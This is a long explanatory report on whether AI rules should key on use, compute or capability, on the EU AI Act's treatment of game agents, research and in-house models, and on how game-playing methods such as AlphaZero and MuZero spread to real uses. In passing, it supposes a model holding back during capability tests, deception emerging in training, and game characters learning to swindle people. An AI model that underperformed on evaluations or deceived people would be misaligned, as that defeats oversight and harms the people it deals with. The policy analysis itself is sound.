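# Use-based AI risk categories and general capabilities developed in harmless settings

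## What does it mean to regulate AI by use, by compute or by capability?

Lawmakers usually impose duties such as testing and record-keeping on an artificial intelligence (AI) system that ranks job applicants but none on a spam filter, even though the two may use similar mathematics. To distinguish between systems, they need a trigger, a fact about a system that brings the duties into force. A use-based trigger depends on the purpose or sector for which someone intends the system, a compute-based trigger on whether training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and a capability-based trigger on whether tests show that a model can do certain things.

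The European Union's AI Act began as a use-based law. Legislators added its chapter on general-purpose models, which draws on compute and capability, only after the European Commission had published its first draft, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Systems outside the Act's listed categories remain mostly unregulated. In the United States, what should trigger regulation is still in dispute. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a proposed compute cutoff could raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models, while a narrow one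 lets dangerous models through. The organization wants Congress to commission a definition based on capabilities.

Regulating AI by use places few or no requirements on game-playing programs, research prototypes and agents in simulated worlds. Critics fear that dangerous abilities could develop in these systems.

### Models, systems and training

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found no consistent distinction between a model and a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (a very large set of numbers) and an architecture (how those numbers fit together), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5, the network that once powered it, is a model.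 The difference has come up in court. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had built around the model elicited the output.

To train a model, a developer exposes it to data and adjusts its parameters step by step. For large models, most of the computation usually goes into one long run on broad data, called pre-training. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour or sharpens particular skills. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn a higher numerical reward become more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the program plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

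Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024).

### Three questions about one model

A hypothetical games studio wants livelier characters for an online strategy game. Its engineers pre-train a model on text and computer code, then post-train it by reinforcement learning, partly in self-play, inside the game world. Characters there bargain, make and break alliances, and write short programs to run their factories. Training takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all, or about a week on 16,000 of those chips. The studio sells the result as entertainment.

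Under a use-based rule, a regulator asks what the product is for, and the answer comes mainly from the studio. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the idea to European product-safety law, where the same synthetic fabric must meet one standard when sold for roads and another when sold for dams. The regulator can ask about purpose as soon as there is one to declare, and again whenever somebody adopts the product for something else. The studio's model is meant for entertainment, so few duties follow.

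Regulating by use works well when the harm comes from the setting in which a system is used. COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is mainly a statistical regression on five or six variables. It would fall far below any plausible compute threshold and show no remarkable abilities in a capability test, yet its scores have informed criminal sentences. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, list it with hiring and credit tools as a source of biased decisions, and advise lawmakers to name the harm first and then find the actor best placed to prevent it. For a sentencing tool, that actor is plausibly the vendor or the court. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, say that discrimination in hiring, education and public services calls for rules on the application.

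A compute-based rule relies on a single number, the amount of compute used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, from the architecture and the amount of data, and they have to budget for it anyway. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute is therefore a practical but rough early warning. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of correlations in which more compute goes with lower loss (the model's error on its training task), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. All of these correlations are loose. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that small, specialised models, such as those for military use, could pose major risks despite using little compute.

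The studio's total falls short of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, though lighter duties for general-purpose models might still apply. The total also reveals little of what happened inside the game. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, while all kinds of post-training improvements could help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Post-training's share of compute has since grown, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry estimates of 10 to 20% of the total. Even at that level, a regulator who has only the total cannot tell whether the studio used the last tenth to train the model to bargain or to improve its grammar.

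The remaining option is to regulate by capability, meaning what the model can do. Testers might ask it to talk strangers into handing over money, or to find flaws in unfamiliar software. The results bear on the danger more directly than a purpose or a FLOP count does. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance proposals, finds several recent authors converging on a model's "capability profile" as the thing to regulate. But testers need a model to test, so they get results during training at the earliest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments fell back on compute. Tying rules to capabilities would be more direct, it argues, but developers often learn of a capability only after training, or even after deployment.

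Tests also can't reliably show that a model lacks an ability. Success shows that the ability is there, but failure may mean only that the testers worded the task badly, or that the developer or the model held back. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), no certifier can foresee every tool a system will use, including tools that nobody has built yet. And if finding a dangerous ability triggers the duties, a developer has a reason not to look, an incentive that Ball and Ramakrishnan call perverse. Even without that incentive, the studio would be unlikely to test its game characters for skill at fraud unless somebody required it to.

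Compute and capability criteria already give conflicting results for real models. The smallest version of ESM3, a model trained on biological sequences, took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about ten times the 10²³ that the European Commission's guidelines use as one sign of a general-purpose model. The guidelines also look for an ability to generate language. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that ESM3 does not qualify if this means human language. Its abilities in biology do not affect that result.

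### The worry, stated exactly

Suppose a developer trains a model in a benign setting (one where failure does little harm), such as a game, a simulation, a research project or ordinary coding work. The model acquires an ability there that would be dangerous elsewhere. The only rule in force depends on the model's declared use, so nobody has a duty to look for the ability. The model then does harm, or reaches someone who can do harm with it, before any use-based duty applies.

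The argument depends mostly on its last step. If the studio licenses its model to a bank for negotiating with debtors, the model's purpose changes, and a use-based rule can apply from then on. Anyone who thinks such rules are inadequate has to show why reclassifying the model at that point would fail.

Sometimes a model would never be reclassified, because a fraudster who gets hold of it declares no purpose to anyone. Reclassification can also come too late, because some dangers arise before any new use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive, if it arises, will probably develop during training, and that users will generally have little ability to detect it. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, raises a similar difficulty if the law applies only once a model is sold or released.

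A rule can also apply on time and still be impossible to comply with. Many duties for high-risk systems concern design and data, but a city office that adopts a finished general-purpose model cannot choose training data to suit its residents. Boine and Rolnick wrote that such provisions in a 2023 draft of the Act "assume that the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". Their criticism fits the Act's original design better than the final law, which added a chapter on general-purpose models.

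Advocates of use-based rules, on the other hand, argue that these rules leave developers free to experiment. Many game programs will only ever play games, and a requirement to test them all for dangerous abilities would tie up scarce expertise in tests that mostly find nothing.

### Three kinds of transfer

Claims that something "moved" from games into serious use often run together three different events.

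Method transfer means using an algorithm, training code or know-how from one field to build a new system in another. Suppose engineers at an electricity company use the studio's published self-play code to train a power-grid controller from scratch. The controller has its own developer and purpose, so regulators can ask all three questions about it directly and would gain little by regulating the game. Regulation is harder when the method itself is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a foreign adversary stealing a powerful algorithmic secret and building its own models with it. Rules about the victim's models would not prevent that. Security duties on the company that holds the secret fit better, because legislators would also struggle to describe such an algorithm in advance without revealing something about it.

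Model transfer means putting a trained model to a new use with little or no further training. Boine and Rolnick recount two examples. Researchers got an open-source drug-discovery model to propose 40,000 possible chemical weapons by making it reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Another group got a large language model to reproduce COMPAS scores, though it wasn't built for that purpose. Because the change of use is a definite event, the law can hold whoever makes the change responsible for the result. This suits a court that adopts a language model for sentencing, but it does little to stop someone who wants to poison people. In that case, the original developer's decisions about access and release matter far more.

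Skill transfer occurs when training a model on one kind of task makes the same model better at a different kind. GPT-4 could play chess, though badly, and OpenAI had not set out to teach it. Boine and Rolnick think it probably picked the game up from descriptions in its training text. They also report that training on ordinary language together with code enabled models to solve complex mathematical problems. In the studio's case, practice at bargaining could make a character good at swindling real people. This would not trigger a use-based rule, because no one has sold, copied or relabelled anything. Someone has to test the model, or use a proxy such as compute to identify it for testing, and the duty has to fall on the developer.

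### What would count as evidence

If a game company later uses the same algorithm to build a medical tool, that is method transfer. It is a weak objection to use-based rules, because the medical tool gets its own classification. Model transfer is a stronger objection if the new use falls outside the rules or the duties come too late to help.

Evidence that skills transfer from games to dangerous tasks would be the most telling. The cleanest test is to train only one of two copies of a model on the game, then test both on a dangerous task outside it. A clear advantage for the trained copy would support the worry that harmless training can build dangerous capabilities. The size of the gain also matters. If ordinary training on text and code produces the same gain, a special rule for games would achieve little. The legal part of the argument needs separate evidence that no compute or capability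 rule already covered the model and that a duty at the point of use could not have prevented the harm.

The worry would weaken if skills learned in games repeatedly failed to carry over under serious testing, or if each move into high-stakes work turned out to need new data, new training and a new developer. It would also weaken if new uses regularly fell into a regulated category before anyone came to harm. One negative test is little evidence because, as Heim and Koessler point out, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability. If dangerous abilities turned out to come mainly from the coding and scientific training that companies give their commercial models, the worry would still apply, but regulators who were watching games would have been watching the wrong harmless setting.

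## Where does the EU AI Act put game agents, research models and simulated worlds?

The AI Act separately classifies finished systems by what their providers intend them for and models by how general they are, with training compute as a rough guide to generality. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable, describes this as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Most game agents are subject to few or no duties under either classification. Many research models fall under neither, because the Act exempts much of the work developers do before release.

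### Sorting systems by use

A system's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider writes down the system's intended purpose, including the specific context and conditions of use, and decides whether the system is high-risk. National market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) asks providers to state unambiguously what a system does and what it is for. It also distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside it. A strategy game would normally still count as a game even if players could easily use its characters for fraud.

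The EU AI Act bans some practices, whatever the provider calls the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. Games are not exempt, so a studio whose characters used deceptive techniques to push players into serious harm could break the ban on manipulation.

The AI Act's newest ban depends on what a system can do as well as its intended purpose, although it covers only one type of harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, outlaws systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not market a system intended for this. It also may not market one whose design, training or capabilities make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome",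 unless the system has adequate safeguards. A character-design tool inside a video game could fail that test even if its maker never intended it to produce such material.

Systems that are not banned may still be high-risk under Article 6, which has two routes into that class. The product-safety route covers a system that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. It applies only if the product must be assessed by an outside body. For example, a controller that learned to steer surgical instruments in a simulated operating theatre becomes high-risk once a manufacturer builds it into a surgical robot as a safety component and the robot requires such an assessment. Its training in a simulator does not affect this classification. Under the Omnibus, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component,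 unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

An AI system can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. The list includes scoring exams, sorting CVs, rating borrowers and identifying people remotely by their faces, along with certain uses in policing, migration and the courts. It has no entry for games, entertainment or simulation. The list therefore doesn't cover a planning program that controls armies in a strategy game, but it would cover the same program if a company used it to allocate shifts to warehouse staff based on their behaviour.

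The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without new legislation. Article 7(1) limits additions to areas the annex already covers, so the Commission could add a new kind of hiring tool but not a heading for games. Its first review, dated 22 May 2026, found no need for immediate changes to the list, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The same review identified the gap that the ban on intimate images has since filled, which suggests that the process can identify a new harm once it is visible.

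Below the high-risk class, providers of chatbots and content generators must tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output. The Act largely leaves everything else alone. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page gives AI-powered games and spam filters as examples and describes them as "not regulated or affected" by the law, which is slightly too strong. Games must still comply with the Act's bans, and a studio whose characters chat freely with players would probably have to tell them that they are talking to a machine. Every provider, including a games company, must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. But none of these duties would lead anyone to find out what a game agent has learned to do.

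### Why legislators added a track for models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained only rules based on use. Boine and Rolnick subtitled their 2023 paper on the draft *Trying to Fit a Square Peg Into a Round Hole*. The rules fit large language models poorly because they depended on a system's purpose, and a company that trains such a model has no single purpose to declare. If the law had made the company responsible for every possible use, it would have had to meet the rules for exam scoring, border control and hiring all at once. The duties could instead have applied only once a customer chose a use, but they would then have fallen on buyers like the city office in the previous section.

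The Council and the Parliament added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models to the Act. They reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The chapter requires a model's provider to keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate other models.

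The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different systems. This definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a studio can't avoid the rules for general-purpose models by selling its model only as a game. The model falls outside those rules only if it lacks the required generality or a research exemption applies.

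### The chess model that stays outside

The definition does not specify how general a model must be, so companies have to judge for themselves. The European Commission decided it could not list every qualifying ability, and in July 2025 it proposed a rule of thumb. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Language includes speech, and text includes computer code.

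The compute figure comes from one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles). Lawmakers wrote there that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training compute rises in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. A common approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word:

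C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability, but prefers it because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

The Commission chose the types of output for a different reason. Models that produce language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators qualify because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

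The Commission also considered research models when it set the threshold. It had first consulted on a lower figure, but several of its reference examples below 10²³ FLOP were models that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained purely for research. Officials therefore judged them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover and raised the threshold.

One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically to play chess or video games using 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. If the model cannot produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video, it fails the output part of the test. If it can also perform only a narrow set of tasks, the Commission treats this as confirmation that the model is not general-purpose. A model of weather patterns or physical systems, also trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, is not general-purpose for the same reasons.

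The chess example assumes that the model has learned only to play chess. The guidelines don't require game developers to test this assumption. The Commission may consider benchmarks in future, and has promised to keep looking for measures of generality that smaller companies could use.

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model's generality can override the compute test. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP passes the test because it produces text and exceeds the threshold, but it falls outside the chapter if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, a model that fails the test is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the compute test as "not an absolute rule". A game agent that acquired broad abilities would therefore come under the chapter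 even if it produced no text. But the company would first have to recognise those abilities, and it could not learn of them from its compute records or marketing.

The same distinction applies to simulated worlds. An agent that learns to walk, build or trade in a virtual landscape and outputs only movements resembles the chess player. If it also talks to other agents or writes programs, its output counts as language and its training compute becomes relevant. Software that generates an explorable world from a written description seems close to a text-to-video model, so its developer would find it harder to argue that it belongs with the weather simulators. The Commission gives no example of this kind of software.

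The Act would apply to the hypothetical games studio from the previous section. Its model exceeds the compute figure and produces both text and code, so it is probably a general-purpose model, although the finished game is still in the class the Council describes as unregulated. Putting the model inside a game sold in Europe counts as placing it on the market. The studio would have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. It would not have to check whether practice at bargaining had made the characters good at deceiving people, because the duty to evaluate for such risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

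### Research, prototypes and models used in-house

Three provisions keep research outside the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose models, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

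Article 2(6) can exempt a model from the Act for its whole life, but only if scientific research is its sole purpose. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reads "sole purpose" as covering both a model's training and its use. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo borrows from European chemicals law, where the term means work done under controlled conditions, at laboratory scale, and not aimed at developing a product. A simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies would qualify, as would a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. The Commission could choose a broader reading that includes research on the scale of a particle collider.

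Under Apollo's reading, an agent in a simulated world loses this protection if its developer also uses it to improve a product. A university laboratory studying how artificial agents learn to cooperate would usually keep the protection. A company running the same experiment to build a better sales assistant would have to rely on Article 2(8), which applies only until the assistant enters service and does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The company could therefore train the agent on simulated customers without triggering the Act, but could not assume the same for a trial on real ones.

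A model that a company uses itself and never sells is the harder problem. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but the AI Act has no such express requirement. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers whether the Act applies anyway and treats the question as open.

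Pistillo's simplest argument for coverage rests on the phrase "putting into service", which the Act defines as supplying a system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its European staff an internal coding agent seems to put it into service. He also cites the rule on deployers, which applies to anyone established in the Union who uses an AI system under their own authority and makes no exception for those who also built it. Even a system that runs entirely abroad could be covered if the company sends its output to staff in Europe who use it.

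A fourth possible argument is that "placing on the market" includes use in the developer's own business. Pistillo notes that the definition refers to supply "in the course of a commercial activity" and does not require a sale. But he admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

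The Act applies to an AI system when somebody puts it into service, but to a general-purpose model when somebody places it on the market. A company could argue that it never placed its internal model on the market. Recital 97 supports that argument, because it states that the duties for general-purpose models should start at market placement. It also excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

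Pistillo replies that a bare model is of little use to a company's engineers. To do serious work, it needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of a system. Once the company puts that system into service, Recital 97 treats the model inside it as placed on the market too. This seems the most convincing part of his case because it matches how developers use their best models, although a court would still have to reconcile it with the exclusion for purely internal processes.

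The Commission takes a middle position in its published answers, counting internal use as market placement when the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or affects the rights of people in the Union. An AI agent that writes most of a company's commercial software would plausibly meet that condition, but one that only helps researchers plan experiments might not, even if it were more capable.

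However, Article 2(8) may be the more important exemption for abilities that first appear in a harmless setting, because skills develop during training, which generally comes before any internal or external deployment. Apollo notes that the exact scope of the exempt activity remains undefined, including whether it covers all of pre-training and post-training. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess risks throughout the model's life, including before release. Developers of other models have no such duty under the Act during training.

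### What happens when the use changes

Defenders of use-based rules can point to Article 25, which deals with products that change after their release. It moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third case, which also covers general-purpose systems, is the one that matters for a game agent.

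Suppose a bank licenses the studio's game system. If the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, that use is on the Annex III list, and the bank takes over the duties of a provider. If the bank instead uses the characters to negotiate repayments with people already in debt, its position is less certain, because that use doesn't clearly match anything on the list. The system is reclassified only if its new use is listed, however risky the change may be.

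Under the Omnibus, the original provider stops being the system's provider after such a change, but must cooperate closely with the company that takes over. Where relevant, it must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can be fined for breaking these obligations. This partly answers the complaint that downstream companies inherit duties they have no means of meeting.

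However, the original provider can avoid the obligation by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A games company has good reason to put this restriction in its licence. A bank that ignored it would still become the provider, and would have to show that the system was safe without help from the people who trained it. Even a cooperative studio could pass on only the failures it knew about, and it would have had little reason to look for failures outside the game.

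Systems with a broad purpose raise a different difficulty, because their uses can change quickly without anyone modifying the system. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, if a provider presents its system as useful across many contexts and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of the intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk from the outset, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable given its capabilities. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not change this if the provider's advertising or examples promote the excluded uses.

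Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, writes that the passage upsets some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. Under the same passage, the games studio's character engine would be high-risk from the day of sale if the studio advertised it as an agent for any business task. The same engine, with the same abilities, would be an ordinary game component if the studio sold it only as part of a strategy game and described it that way throughout.

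The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy, but none had appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the rules apply

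The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. According to the European Parliament, the two European standards bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards.

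| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Scope and definitions, AI literacy, the eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
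| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I (previously 2 August 2027) |

The chapter on general-purpose models already applies, and the Commission can enforce it with fines. Because of the postponement, the high-risk rules, which were the core of the original proposal, do not apply yet. Article 25 is also postponed, so a company that turned a game agent into a hiring tool in December 2026 would not take on a high-risk provider's duties for another year. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start will have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

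### A narrow, dangerous model with no listed use

The two classifications leave a gap between them. The use-based rules cover systems intended for a listed purpose, and the model chapter covers models with a wide range of abilities. A model that does only one dangerous thing well meets neither condition if its provider declares an unlisted purpose. The Commission doesn't describe this gap in its guidelines, but it follows from the worked examples.

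For example, a company might use reinforcement learning to train a model on a hacking game. The model becomes very good at finding flaws in the software that runs factories, and poor at everything else. The company sells it as a puzzle game for programmers, a use that Annex III does not list. Under the Commission's shortcut, the general-purpose chapter would seem to apply, because training took 10²⁴ FLOP and the model writes code. But paragraph 20 excludes the model, as it does the speech transcriber, because it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission also cannot designate it as a systemic risk, because that label applies only to general-purpose models.

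The drug-discovery model that researchers turned towards chemical weapons is in much the same position under the Act. Searching for medicines is not an Annex III use, and designing molecules is a narrow skill. A laboratory that built such a model only for science could also claim the exemption in Article 2(6). Someone who later used it to make a poison would be committing a crime but not declaring a new intended purpose, so Article 25 would not reclassify the model.

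## What has moved from game-playing research into consequential uses?

How much that gap matters depends on what has come out of harmless settings so far, and game-playing research has a long record. Methods developed or tested on games have since reached video streaming, programming libraries, robotics, chat assistants and military planning. In each case, people carried over an algorithm, training code or expertise, not a finished game-playing model, and then trained or computed something new for the new task.

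### How AlphaGo's method became portable

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. A game of Go lasts around 150 moves with around 250 choices at each, so no computer can search every possibility. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains how DeepMind overcame this problem by combining existing methods at a very large scale.

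AlphaGo's policy network gave each possible move a probability, and its value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players, after which it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program. After further training on more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, it won 85%. The value network learned to predict results from another 30 million self-play games. During matches, AlphaGo used its networks to guide Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along the most promising lines. Go programs had used this kind of search since the 2000s.

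DeepMind then removed the parts that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, and AlphaZero applied the same design to chess and shogi. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in both games within 24 hours.

AlphaZero improves by repeating a loop. Given a position, its network outputs a probability p for each legal move and a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search then tries many continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. Because it looks ahead, the search usually arrives at better move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess. The program picks its move using π, plays on to the end of the game and records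 the result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce an error:

E = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The squared term is small when the network predicted the result well. The sum over possible moves a contributes least when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The full formula also penalises large parameters. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search had to compute. The improved network then makes the search more effective, which provides better examples for the next round of training.

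Nothing in this loop refers to Go. An engineer can try it on any problem that has a set of permitted moves, a way to simulate their effects and a score at the end. The trained network is much less portable. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. (Language models trained on games might behave differently, because one model handles many tasks.)

MuZero (2020) made the method even easier to apply to new problems, because nobody had to program the rules into it. It learned to predict how good a position was, which action was best and how good the last action had been, and it used those predictions to plan. It matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned to play Atari video games.

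### Video compression, sorting and proofs

MuZero's first use outside research was in video compression at YouTube. Compression software must set how much detail to discard from each frame. Using more data on one frame leaves less for the others, so the choices form a sequence, much like moves in a game.

Video compression differs from board games in important ways. Google DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) explains that a board game has one known environment, whereas every uploaded video is different, and that the agent must balance picture quality against a limit on file size. The team therefore invented a reward called self-competition, which compared the agent's latest attempt with its own past performance and counted the result as a win or a loss. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mankowitz, Broshear and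 colleagues (2022) reported files 6.28% smaller on average than those from the standard software, at equal quality. The networks were new, but the algorithm came from the game-playing research, and two of the researchers, Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, had also worked on AlphaZero.

DeepMind adapted AlphaZero into AlphaDev, a system for finding sorting programs. Each move added an instruction to a short program, and programs scored higher if they sorted correctly and ran fast. AlphaTensor used the same general approach to look for ways of multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) gives results for several of these projects.

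| Task | System | Reported gain | Where the result went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video compression | MuZero | 4% less data at the same quality | Part of YouTube's live traffic |
| Sorting | AlphaDev | 70% for short sequences, about 1.7% for those over 250,000 items | The LLVM standard C++ library |
| Hashing (turning data into short codes for storage and lookup) | AlphaDev | 30% for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes | The Abseil programming library |
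| Scheduling work in data centres | AlphaZero | Up to 19% less underused hardware | Experimental trials |

Even less of the AI itself went into use in the sorting and hashing projects than in the video project. Programmers who use the LLVM library get an ordinary routine that they can read and test, with no neural network in it. Still, Google DeepMind's *AlphaZero and MuZero* reports that the new sorting, hashing and matrix algorithms are used trillions of times a day. These efficiency gains carry little of the danger that worries critics of use-based rules.

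AlphaProof is closer to a general ability. It writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. As in a game, the statement left to prove is the position, each proof step is a move, and the checker enforces the rules. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, performed at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only part of AlphaProof's method came from games, since it combined AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search with language models, which came from a different line of research.

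### A robot hand trained with code from a video game

OpenAI reused training code outside the game it was written for. It had built the code, a system called Rapid, to train OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight over a map. Rapid ran a reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), across thousands of processors. PPO makes a policy more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected, while limiting how far the policy can change in one step.

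OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) describes Dactyl, a system that used Rapid to control a human-like robot hand. Dactyl had to turn a block in the hand's palm until a chosen face pointed the right way. OpenAI kept the algorithm and the training code but changed the network's architecture, the environment and the hyperparameters (settings such as how fast the network learns). *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) says the team used the distributed version of PPO from OpenAI Five "without any modifications". The team did have to write a new reward. The hand earned points for rotating the block towards its target and 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping it.

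Training ran on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics chips, and collected about 100 years of simulated experience in 50 hours. Learning to turn the block in a single fixed simulation took only about 3 years of experience. OpenAI needed the rest because its simulator was inaccurate and could not, for example, reproduce the rubber on the fingertips. The engineers therefore randomly varied friction, weights, gravity and other properties, hoping that a network that learned to cope with many slightly different simulations would also cope with the real world.

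On the physical hand, the network trained this way managed a median of 13 rotations before it dropped the block or ran out of time. A network trained without the random variation had a median of zero. But a policy for a sphere achieved only a few successes in a row, perhaps because the engineers had not varied how objects roll.

Dactyl's network was trained in simulation and then worked on a physical robot hand without further training, which makes it the closest example in this record to model transfer. But the network did the same task in both settings, so anyone who asked about its purpose during training would have learned its eventual use. It used nothing that OpenAI Five had learned about Dota 2.

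### Learning from human preferences

A method that researchers first scaled up on games and simulated robots later became a standard way to train chat assistants. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents for tasks whose goals are hard to write down, such as cleaning a table. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers:

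P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

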